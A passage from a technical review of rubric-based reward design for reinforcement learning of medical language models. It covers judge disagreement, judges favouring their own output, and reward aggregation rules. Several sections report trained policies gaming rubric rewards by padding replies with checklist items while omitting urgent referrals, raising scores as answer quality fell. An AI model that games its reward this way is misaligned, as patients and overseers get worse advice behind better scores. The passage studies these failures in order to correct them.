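Because of such differences, scores from different judges can't be compared. Gumus cites WellnessBench, a set of health conversations with adolescents, where switching to a new judge changed the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. In Gumus's own benchmark, two judges agreed on 94% of verdicts, but their disagreements clustered on one penalty for citing irrelevant sources, which was enough to change the models' ranking.

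A judge that took the same number of points from every reply would not affect GRPO training, which uses only the differences between replies. In practice, judges are stricter on some criteria than others, which changes what the policy learns. A criterion that the judge almost always passes adds the same points to nearly every reply, so it has little influence on training, whatever weight the physicians gave it.

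### Clearer wording

If judges disagree because a criterion is vague, rewriting it might help. Han and Kim tested a way to do this without human input. Five judges applied a rubric to sample texts, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the parts they disagreed on most.

For ratings of news summaries, the rewriting made the judges agree more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting randomly chosen parts instead left it at 0.572, so targeting the disputed parts mattered. But the judges agreed no more closely with human experts. Their rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.501 before the rewriting and 0.494 after.

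This makes sense because a model that rewrites a vague criterion has to pick one reading, which may not be the one the humans intended. For example, it might rewrite "inform the clinic" to require that the patient phone today. Every judge could then apply the criterion the same way and fail a reply that physicians would have accepted.

On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Alpha fell from 0.375 to 0.362, and the judges' macro-F1 against physicians fell from 0.681 to 0.659, a drop small enough to be due to chance given the number of comparisons. The test was weak because the procedure changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the cases.

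Han and Kim found an obvious fault in one criterion, which passes a reply only if it does not ask the user for more information. When they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a reply made up entirely of such questions, it correctly explained that the reply should fail but returned the verdict "true". Wang and colleagues had banned "does not" from their penalties to prevent this kind of error.

### Local clinicians in Rwanda

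HealthBench's physicians work in many countries, but a developer may need to know how clinicians in one place would judge a model's answers. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected questions from community health workers in Rwanda and answers from language models and clinicians. Six other clinicians and five language models scored about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria.

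A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected mark was almost certainly within 0.2 of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, and the other judges on two or fewer. The best weighted combination of judges met it on five. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight.

Comparing average scores is a fairly lenient test, because a judge can have the right average and still mark down the wrong answers. The average kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. A developer who looked only at agreement between judges would have trusted them too much.

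All the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect mark for avoiding demographic bias, while the local clinicians saw potential bias in some. Scores this uniform would have had almost no effect on training if used as a reward. The judges did better at rating whether answers showed an understanding of the local context, so a general ignorance of Rwanda doesn't explain the failure.

Clinicians and GPT-5 slightly preferred longer answers, while Claude and Gemini preferred them much more strongly. Most judges detected important omissions but penalized irrelevant material too little. Training a policy on their scores would therefore encourage rambling answers.

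Most judges also agreed less with the clinicians when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, although gpt-oss-120b agreed more. The main argument for using them anyway is cost. A clinician's evaluation cost $9.17 per answer, compared with about $0.12 for the most expensive judge.

Williams and colleagues gave their judge a simple prompt without Rwandan guidelines and had it score broad criteria from 1 to 5. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria depend less on the judge's knowledge, which may be why its grader agreed more closely with physicians.

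Even specific criteria can be wrong for the place where the patient lives, and a judge that applies them faithfully will then misgrade replies. In *JHealthBench-L*, a reply to someone with chest pain correctly gave Japan's ambulance number, 119. It scored 0.51 under a direct translation of the original rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 after Japanese physicians adapted the rubric.

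### Judges and their own model family

A judge may also favor answers from the model it runs on. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the sources hidden. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

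All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Scoring the answers on five broad criteria first did not remove the effect, and telling the judges which model had written each answer weakened it slightly. The effect was smaller in consultations with simulated patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. No physician ranked the answers, so the study does not show which rankings were right.

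*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that some judges favor their own replies even on yes-or-no criteria, which leave less room for taste. On HealthBench, the study used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. When a reply failed a criterion by that standard, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to pass its own reply as an unrelated model's. This raised the score GPT-5 gave itself by about 4 points. Across all the judges, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

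Other models showed no such bias. The ratio was 1.00 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Llama 4 Maverick judged itself more strictly, at 0.71. The bias was stronger on penalties and on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy.

Judges' bias toward their own output also appeared when correctness could be tested objectively. Pombal and colleagues had judges predict whether code would pass a set of tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when code failed, it was 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. This is probably because a model that misinterprets a problem when writing the code makes the same mistake when checking it. In medicine, a model used as both policy and judge could similarly recommend a wrong dose and then approve it.

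This possibility matters for training because developers often take the policy and the judge from the same model family. Doctor-R1 used copies of Qwen3-8B for both. A judge's general bias toward its own style would raise every score in a GRPO group and mostly cancel out, but if the judge and the policy shared a mistake about a drug, the judge would not penalize it in any of the replies.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias, but did not eliminate it, on criteria that a program could check. The source of the policy's training data also matters, because a policy trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's habits. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had trained their models on answers from gpt-oss-120b, so they chose two of their three judges from families unrelated to it.

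## How verdicts are combined into one reward

The judge returns a list of verdicts on each reply, but GRPO needs one number, so an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into a single reward. Two rules can push a policy in opposite directions even when the criteria and verdicts are the same.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old has a fever. At this age a fever can be the only sign of a serious infection, so the baby needs to see a doctor urgently. An invented rubric for the case has six criteria:

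| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby seen urgently | 10 | met | not met |
| Explains that a fever this young can mean a serious infection | 6 | met | met |
| Advises offering feeds often | 5 | not met | met |
| Advises keeping track of wet nappies | 4 | not met | met |
| Advises light clothing | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | not met | met |

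Reply A is two sentences long. Reply B looks more helpful and even mentions the danger, but it never tells the parent to do anything about it.

### Three formulas and what GRPO does with them

The most common rule is the normalised weighted sum, which HealthBench also uses for its scores:

reward = points for the criteria met ÷ total positive points

Penalties lower the numerator, and trainers usually clip the result to between 0 and 1. Reply A scores 16/30 = 0.53 and Reply B scores 20/30 = 0.67, so Reply B, which lacks the referral, gets the higher reward.

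A trainer can instead show the judge the whole checklist and ask for one overall score:

reward = the judge's score from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

This formula does not set a weight for each criterion. A judge that assesses the case accurately can mark Reply B down heavily for the missing referral, but a less accurate one may just count how many criteria the reply meets.

Strict grouping sorts the criteria into groups and pays for a group only if everything in it holds:

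reward = points of the groups whose criteria all hold ÷ total points of all groups

A penalty "holds" when the reply avoids the fault. If the referral and its reason form one group worth 16 points, and the four home-care items form another worth 14, reply A completes the first group and its score stays at 0.53. Reply B loses that whole group because it omits the referral, and gets 14/30 = 0.47, so A now ranks above B.

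If these two replies were the whole GRPO group, the weighted sum would give B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1, and grouping would swap the two values. The narrow margin between the rewards doesn't make the advantages smaller, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

A larger group of replies shows more of how each rule behaves. In the next table, Reply C only tells the parent to get the baby seen urgently, and Reply D only gives the home-care advice. The last column adds a safety gate, which sets the reward to zero if the referral is missing and otherwise uses the weighted sum. Advantages are in brackets.

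| Reply | Weighted sum | Strict groups | Gate on the referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: referral and reason | 0.53 (+0.28) | 0.53 (+0.78) | 0.53 (+1.39) |
| B: everything but the referral | 0.67 (+1.39) | 0.47 (+0.47) | 0 (−0.95) |
| C: referral only | 0.33 (−1.39) | 0 (−1.72) | 0.33 (+0.51) |
| D: home care only | 0.47 (−0.28) | 0.47 (+0.47) | 0 (−0.95) |

The weighted sum pushes the policy hardest towards B and hardest away from C, even though C gives the most important advice, which is to take the baby to a doctor. Strict grouping ranks A first but pushes the policy even harder away from C, because C earns nothing for the referral without giving the reason for it. Strict grouping also mildly encourages both replies that keep the baby at home. Only the gate separates the replies that send the baby to a doctor from those that don't.

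*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), an emergency medicine environment for testing models, uses such a gate, and Doctor-R1's veto is similar. Models in *HealthCraft* routinely met 10 of a task's 11 criteria but scored zero because the one they missed was critical to safety. Dent has used the gate to evaluate models but not to train one. In training, if every reply in a group missed the referral, they would all score zero and GRPO would get no learning signal from the case. Dent also warns that criteria that only require a model to refrain from something were met 92.9% of the time in a small pilot, so a policy could easily collect those points.

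### The weighted sum against one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with an overall score in their main experiment, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on their own medical questions and tested it on HealthBench. For the sum, they weighted each criterion by its label: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", a common mistake to avoid.

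The overall score did better, and it beat direct overall scoring, where the judge sees no rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench. This relative gain is smaller than the 50% gain for policies trained on HealthBench conversations. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect how that model tends to score. The benefit also varied across the four training judges tested. Giving the judge a rubric added 4.7 points with a 7B Qwen model but only 0.1 with the 14B version.

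Both rules used the same criteria, so the weighted sum's disadvantage comes from how it weights them. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. But the exact weights seem to have hardly mattered in their tests, where a policy trained without the importance labels scored 38.8% and one trained with them scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Using the same four generic criteria, such as "concise" and "correct", for every question did worse than using criteria written for each question.

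The wording of the pitfalls may also have made the summed reward worse. Gunjal and colleagues say that pitfalls are phrased positively (for example, the reply avoids misinformation), so meeting one earns points. But the prompt that generated the criteria told the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One published example reads, in part, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Unless someone reworded such items before training, a judge that took this one literally would mark it as met when the reply left the risks out, and the omission would earn points. A judge giving an overall score is more likely to recognize the item's purpose.

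### A variance-aware reward for heart questions

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate verdicts but changes the formula that combines them. The new formula is meant to give clearly different rewards to replies of different quality. It is also meant to give more reward for doing well on a long rubric, because the researchers consider meeting 17 of 18 criteria harder than meeting 5 of 5.

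Their best rule first computes an effective score:

effective score = share of positive points earned − 0.5 × share of penalty points incurred (never below 0)

It then applies a curve and a bonus for the number of criteria, n:

reward = 20 × (effective score)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n) ÷ log 26)

A simpler version gives up to 15 points in proportion to the criteria met, less a penalty, and adds 5 for a perfect reply.

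The team trained Qwen3-14B on heart-related questions from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, with six replies per question, and tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.362 |
| Weighted sum, as in Rubrics as Rewards | 0.396 |
| One overall score, as in Rubrics as Rewards | 0.412 |
| Simpler version with a bonus for perfection | 0.498 |
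| Curve and bonus for rubric length | 0.502 |

The gains look large, but the bonus for rubric length can't be the cause. All six replies to a question are scored with the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number, which GRPO's advantage formula cancels exactly. The rest of the reward is a slightly curved version of the weighted sum with a different treatment of weights and penalties. On the fever question, Reply B would still score higher than Reply A, 13.8 to 10.5.

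It is hard to see why such a small change would add 10 points of accuracy. Differences in the weights may have contributed, and so may chance differences between training runs, because the significance tests only cover variation between test questions. Comparing the trained policies with the untrained model also favors reinforcement learning, since every trained policy was first fine-tuned on example answers. The reported F1 scores add no information, because for every model they equal 2 × accuracy ÷ (1 + accuracy).

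A clinician who is also an author of the paper reviewed the best policy's replies to 56 questions and found 34 acceptable as written. Only one reply contained an incorrect fact, but five missed an emergency referral, four gave false reassurance, and eight could have led to serious or life-threatening harm if a patient had acted on them. This is the pattern to expect from a reward that lets other points make up for a missing referral. However, the clinician didn't review the other policies, so the pattern may have nothing to do with the formula.

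### Weights on paper and influence in training

A criterion's points may also differ from its real influence when a judge returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for replies that meet it minus the average score for replies that don't. The criterion's real influence is its points times its gain. If a judge is hesitant about the urgent referral (a gain of 0.4) and sure about light clothing (0.9), the referral's 10 points act like 4 and the clothing's 3 points act like 2.7.

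Stretching every criterion's scores until the gains are equal can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of groups that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching an uncertain judge's scores also magnifies its errors. Capping extreme scores worked better. Turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts created many ties, which lowered the share to 31.4%. None of these tests was medical, and they counted a ranking as correct when replies that met more criteria came first. That standard puts Reply B above Reply A, which is the wrong order, so a more exact sum would only produce this error more reliably.

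In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train on one HealthBench axis at a time, for example completeness, then accuracy, instead of summing across dimensions. Averaged over five runs, Qwen3-4B scored 0.716 this way and 0.690 with the usual sum, and three other model sizes gained between 0.011 and 0.026.

The proposed explanation is that summing blurs the differences between replies, because strength on one axis offsets weakness on another. The variance of the summed reward within a group was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single axes. But GRPO rescales each group's rewards, so a smaller spread does harm only if the judge's noise doesn't shrink with it. Training on one axis also has a drawback, since the reward doesn't penalize inaccurate claims while the policy is training on completeness.

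### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the most thorough test of aggregation in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from RubricHub, whose rubrics have around 30 criteria each. Doubao-mini, a small ByteDance model, supplied the verdicts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the finished policies on two scores. The HealthBench score uses the criteria written for each conversation. The consensus score uses the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training and test whether the reply makes the right main decision for the user.

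With a weighted sum, the HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the consensus score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, a drop that a developer looking only at the HealthBench score would have missed. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with its consensus score falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

Most of the drop in the consensus score came early in training. In a repeat of the 4B runs, the score on 300 conversations fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The policy had learned to write about four times as much. When one test user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion requires a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the policy to ask for the information it needs, which here would obviously include the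 baby's age, or to give advice for each likely situation.

A weighted sum rewards this behaviour because each criterion adds a fixed amount however hard it is to meet. Deciding how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while a reminder to drink fluids takes almost none. The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from simply rewording the answer. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A policy could therefore omit the key advice and still get a higher reward by mentioning one more checklist item.

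Strict grouping changes these incentives. If the criteria succeed or fail independently, the value of making one more likely is:

gain in average reward = rise in the criterion's probability × the group's share of all points × the probability that the rest of the group holds

Suppose a policy gives the urgent referral in 20% of its replies to the fever question and the reason in 90%. Under the weighted sum, raising the referral rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the average reward, and the same rise for the reason adds 0.020. When the two are in one group, the gains are 0.048 and 0.011, so giving the referral more often raises the reward more than four times as much as giving the reason more often.

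### ProRubric

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, groups each question's criteria before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts them into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each dimension as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition that makes the reply fail that dimension regardless of what else it contains. The judge returns one verdict per dimension, and the reward is the weighted share of dimensions the reply passes.

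For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric merged 32 criteria into four dimensions: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A reply fails the first dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The reward is still the points earned divided by the total, so a reply that failed only the first dimension would earn 174/233, or 0.75. Grouping criteria doesn't correct their weights, and here possible causes count twice as much as recognising the emergency.

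The table shows the 4B results, each averaged over three training runs except for the untrained model.

| Reward | HealthBench score | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, corrected weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Original criteria in strict groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
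| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 33.5 | 36.9 |

On the consensus criteria, ProRubric scored 10.8 points higher than the weighted sum but 17.3 points lower than the untrained model. Its HealthBench score was also higher than the weighted sum's. Its replies averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because a policy can still increase its reward by adding material for another dimension. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" met both criteria and was about half as long as the weighted-sum policy's.

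### What the controls rule out

The researchers first suspected reply length, so they halved the maximum. Replies became 42% shorter, but the consensus score rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Long replies seem to result from the incentive, and shortening them doesn't restore the missing decision.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and penalised needless tests. This did not improve the policy either, since each criterion still added to the reward separately.

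The weighted-sum policy scored below the untrained model on the consensus criteria under all three graders, but the size of the fall varied. The headline figure of 28 points, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the largest. The fall was 19 points under GPT-5.6-luna (from 33.7 to 14.4) and 8 under a model from the training judge's own family (from 78.0 to 69.8). ProRubric fell less under these two graders, to 20.3 and 75.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than an average physician does (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1). Every policy was trained with Doubao-mini as the judge, so the controls don't show whether a stronger training judge would have prevented the fall.

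The researchers also tested GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the base model. A weak penalty barely changed the weighted-sum policy's consensus score. A strong one brought that score back to 49.3, but mostly by stopping the policy from learning, and the HealthBench score fell to 28.4. A moderate penalty worked better with ProRubric, which scored 30.5 on HealthBench and 48.0 on the consensus criteria. This kept almost half of ProRubric's HealthBench gain while losing about 6 points on the consensus score, arguably a better tradeoff than the main ProRubric result.

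Ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised the consensus score to 66.3, so the training data was not the problem. It also matched ProRubric on HealthBench, 35.1 to 34.7 on the same conversations. On these two measures, using rubrics to pick good examples worked better than using them as a reward in any of the ways tested. But fine-tuning lowered the score on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1.

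The researchers conclude that the medical criteria are not to blame, but another of their results suggests otherwise. They added a general criterion to every rubric, that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave it a heavy weight, equal to that of an average ProRubric dimension. The weighted sum's consensus score rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as strict grouping achieved with the original criteria, and ProRubric's rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar reversal on criteria that omit important faults, and this result suggests they were at least partly right.

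### Why one overall score did about as well

Asking the judge for one overall score required no grouping or rewriting, yet it matched ProRubric on both measures. With Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly higher on the consensus criteria, 47.6 to 45.8. It also beat the weighted sum in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments and, by a small margin, on the heart questions.

The likely reason is that an overall score doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each item. A judge scoring the whole reply can avoid letting an extra line on nappies make up for a missing referral. In the editing test, naming an item without discussing it raised the overall score by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 under the weighted sum. But deleting the key advice lowered the overall score by only 1.2 points, so the judge was better at ignoring padding than at detecting omissions.

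Two results weaken the case for strict grouping. ProRubric did as well when the judge gave each dimension partial credit on a four-level scale, and merging all the dimensions into one didn't lower the consensus score. In both versions, as with the overall score, the judge considers criteria together before giving credit. This seems to matter much more than whether one missing item costs the group all its credit. The researchers accept this and do not claim that the all-or-nothing rule is better.

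Strict scoring also gives GRPO less to learn from. With a single all-or-nothing dimension, every reply got the same reward in 63% to 66% of the groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. This probably explains the lower HealthBench score. Dimensions with more criteria are harder to satisfy in full, so every reply in a group is more likely to fail them. Partial credit avoids many of these ties, and three-state scoring is a different way to tell a wrong answer from a missing one.

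Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found a clearer disadvantage. They link criteria that depend on each other and reduce the credit for one when its prerequisite fails. Their method, GEAR, keeps 60% of the credit if the dependence is weak and 20% if it is strong. It keeps none if the criterion only applies when the other one holds. With uncertain verdicts, the formula for a criterion with one prerequisite is:

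adjusted score = judge's score × [p + (1 − p) × share kept]

where p is the probability that the prerequisite holds. On the fever question, suppose the explanation of the danger depends strongly on the urgent referral. Reply B then keeps only 1.2 of the 6 points for the explanation, and its reward falls from 0.67 to 0.51, just below Reply A's 0.53. Reply C keeps its 10 points for the referral, where strict grouping would give it nothing.

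Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each rule and tested it on 500 HealthBench conversations. The weighted sum scored 56.7, a hard rule that cancels all credit for criteria that depend on a failed prerequisite scored 54.6, and GEAR scored 62.9. Linking criteria at random gave 55.8, so the gain depends on choosing sensible links. The hard rule probably did worse because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite also cancels valid credit for the criteria that depend on it.

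Strict grouping of the original criteria beat the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so strict grouping isn't always harmful. The two projects used different groupings, models and judges. Lv and colleagues also report only scores on each conversation's own criteria, and in the other study that measure rose while the consensus score halved. People preferred GEAR's replies to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but they were judging how well the replies fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct.

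On science questions, where criteria require derivations, an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of the lost quality, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. It also does not provide the separate verdicts that let a developer see what a reply missed.

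## Training a separate reward model on rubric scores

Whichever rule combines the verdicts, a judge has to produce them first. Take a batch of 64 prompts, with 8 replies to each prompt and 20 criteria for each reply:

64 × 8 × 20 = 10,240 verdicts

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses batches of 64 prompts with 8 replies each and allows 500 updates. With 20 criteria per reply and one batch per update, a judge that checks one criterion per call, as HealthBench's does, would make 10,240 calls before each update and about 5.1 million over the full run. Giving the judge the whole rubric at once would cut this to 512 calls per batch, but it would also make it easier for one verdict to influence the next.

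The alternative is to collect a limited number of verdicts once, train a small model on them, and use that model to compute the reward. The small model can still read each criterion and return a verdict on it, or it can learn the standards during training and then score replies on broad dimensions without seeing any criteria.

### A small judge that reads the criteria

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest cost figures. Its judge is Qwen3-1.7B with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state after it has processed the question, the reply and one criterion. The probe returns the probability that the reply meets the criterion. Only the probe needs training, and the 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts used to train it cost about $2.43.

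Xie and colleagues used this judge to train a 4B policy on science questions from Gunjal and colleagues, and compared the judge with an 8B one that generates its verdicts as text.

| | 1.7B judge with probe | 8B judge that writes verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Length of the whole run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's rubric score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

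Judging took less than a tenth of the time, but the whole run was only 1.26 times faster because judge calls run in parallel and the policy still has to write its replies and update its parameters. The saving would matter more to a trainer who pays for every call to a commercial model.

The policy's higher score is weaker evidence in the comparison with the 8B judge, because GPT-4o both graded the finished policies and labeled the probe's training data. Unlike the 8B judge, the probe had therefore learned GPT-4o's scoring patterns.

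The probe recovered information that the small model could not express in writing. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote its verdicts, its macro-F1 against GPT-4o was 0.443, no better than guessing, but with the probe it was 0.835. Larger models with probes matched GPT-4o more closely, but training with the 8B version produced a worse policy, which scored 0.506. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger judges gave too many replies nearly the same extreme score, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

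A probe trained only on science verdicts reached 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical verdicts. Agreement also fell, from 0.835 to 0.741, on science answers from models absent from the probe's training data. This could be a problem in reinforcement learning, because the policy's writing keeps changing.

Yu and colleagues trained small judges for medical dialogue by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3-4B on GPT-5.4's verdicts, one for conversations and one for requests that include a recording, such as one of a cough. On a reward scale from −1 to 1, a reply with a major violation can't score above 0, and one with a critical violation can't score above −0.5. Reinforcement learning with these judges improved on fine-tuning alone in all five tests. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, labeled the judges' training data and graded the tests, so some of the improvement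 may not hold under a different grader.

### Consistency, readability and new criteria

The table compares the options for the batch of 512 replies. The last column assumes five dimensions.

| | Large prompted judge | Small judge with a probe | Reward model without criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per batch | 10,240 written verdicts | 10,240 short readings | 2,560 short readings |
| Score when the same reply comes back | Can change | Stays the same | Stays the same |
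| What a developer can inspect | Each verdict and its explanation | A probability for each criterion | One score per dimension |
| Adding a criterion | Edit the rubric | Edit the rubric and recheck the judge | Usually collect new data and retrain |

A trained network repeats its mistakes as consistently as its correct scores, and the same is true of the stored scores in MedUPS. The bigger practical difference between a trained reward model and a prompted judge is how easily the criteria can be changed. If the guidance on missed warfarin doses changed, the user of a prompted judge could correct one line of the rubric, but a reward model that doesn't take criteria as input would keep rewarding the old advice until someone retrained it.

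### MR-RML: from a matrix to ranked answers

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, built a reward model that doesn't read criteria. The method, MR-RML, prepares its training data in five steps:

1. Experts and language models define a set of quality dimensions, clinical scenarios and medical disciplines. Crossing the three gives a matrix, and a language model writes questions for each cell. One question asks whether a three-year-old who is taking acetaminophen can also have a combination cold medicine.
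2. A language model writes a rubric for each question, sorted by dimension. For the cold medicine, one criterion requires a warning that both products contain acetaminophen and that the combined dose can damage the liver.
3. Models write answers of different quality. A good answer draws on medical guidelines, a medium one comes from a general medical model, and a poor one contains a deliberate fault, such as a missing interaction warning.
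4. A strong judge, such as GPT-4, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on the parts of every dimension, and the scores add up to a total for the dimension.
5. For each dimension, the answer with the highest total becomes the good example and the one with the lowest becomes the poor example. The medium example is a random answer from in between.

The judge's scores therefore determine which answers count as good or poor. An answer that its writer intended to be good can serve as the poor example for a dimension if the judge scored it lowest there.

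### The geometry of the two ranking losses

The reward model turns each text into an embedding, which is a vector. It embeds the question together with a written description of one dimension, such as medication safety, and uses the direction of the resulting vector as the axis for that dimension. It also embeds each answer together with its question.

Each answer's arrow ends some distance along the axis and some distance to the side of it. Training moves these endpoints so that the good answer is the farthest along the axis and the closest to it, the poor answer is the least far along and the farthest from it, and the medium answer is between them on both measures.

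In symbols, with the axis scaled to a length of 1:

along = answer vector · axis

off = length of (answer vector − along × axis)

Each measure has its own ranking loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss along = −log σ(along of good − along of medium) − log σ(along of medium − along of poor)

loss off = −log σ(off of poor − off of medium) − log σ(off of medium − off of good)

total loss = α × loss along + (1 − α) × loss off

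The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A term is close to zero when the better answer scores much higher than the worse one, and it grows when the worse answer scores higher. The setting α, between 0 and 1, balances the two losses.

Suppose the good, medium and poor answers lie 3, 2 and 1 units along the axis, and 1, 2 and 3 units to the side of it. The difference between neighboring answers is always 1, so each term is 0.31 and each loss is 0.63. If the poor answer lay 4 units along the axis instead, the loss along the axis would rise to 2.44, and training would push that answer back.

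Lengthening an answer's vector without changing its direction can lower the first loss, because the tip moves farther along the description's direction. The second loss counters this by penalising the tip's distance to the side, which also grows. Together, the losses favour good answers whose vectors point more nearly the same way as the description's.

Both losses use only the order of the answers, not the size of the gap between them. They therefore treat an answer with a fatal dose the same as a slightly incomplete one if each ranks last in its own set.

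### HealthBench results and what they leave open

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the answers with the highest total scores, then trained it with GRPO, using the reward model's scores. In November 2025, the resulting model, Shanzhi-M1, scored 62.7 on the full HealthBench and 44.7 on HealthBench-Hard. OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8 on the full set, and GPT-5 was the only other model in the comparison to score above 40 on HealthBench-Hard. The reported relative gains of 45% and 85% imply that Qwen3-32B started at about 43 on the full set and 24 on HealthBench-Hard.

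These were strong results for an open model of that size in late 2025. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported a score of 38.98 on HealthBench-Hard with a policy an eighth as large. Some researchers have moved to HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 tasks written by physicians. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, raised a 27B model's score on it from 37.4 to 51.6. These scores aren't comparable with MR-RML's, because the tasks differ and HealthBench Professional lowers the score as replies grow beyond 2,000 characters.

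It is unclear how much the reward model contributed to Shanzhi-M1's scores. Jin and colleagues call the geometric losses "significantly superior" to conventional reward model training, but they don't give figures for a model trained without them or report a score after the fine-tuning stage alone. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning on the best-scored answers matched the best rubric reward on HealthBench, so fine-tuning could also account for Shanzhi-M1's scores.

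The labels are another weak point. A language model produces them, and Jin and colleagues report no comparison between the reward model's scores and physicians' judgements. They say their method cuts expert labour by more than 90% because experts only define and check the standards, but this also means that nobody with medical training checks the individual scores the reward model learns from.

The final reward is an unweighted sum of the dimension scores. Jin and colleagues criticise fixed weights, arguing that urgency matters most in an emergency while a chronic illness calls for thorough follow-up advice, yet their sum treats every dimension alike in both cases. As with a weighted sum, high scores on other dimensions can make up for a missing referral. The dimensions may also count unequally in practice, because the ranking losses don't put their scores on a common scale, so a dimension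 whose scores vary more will have more influence on GRPO.

### A judge trained on physicians' verdicts

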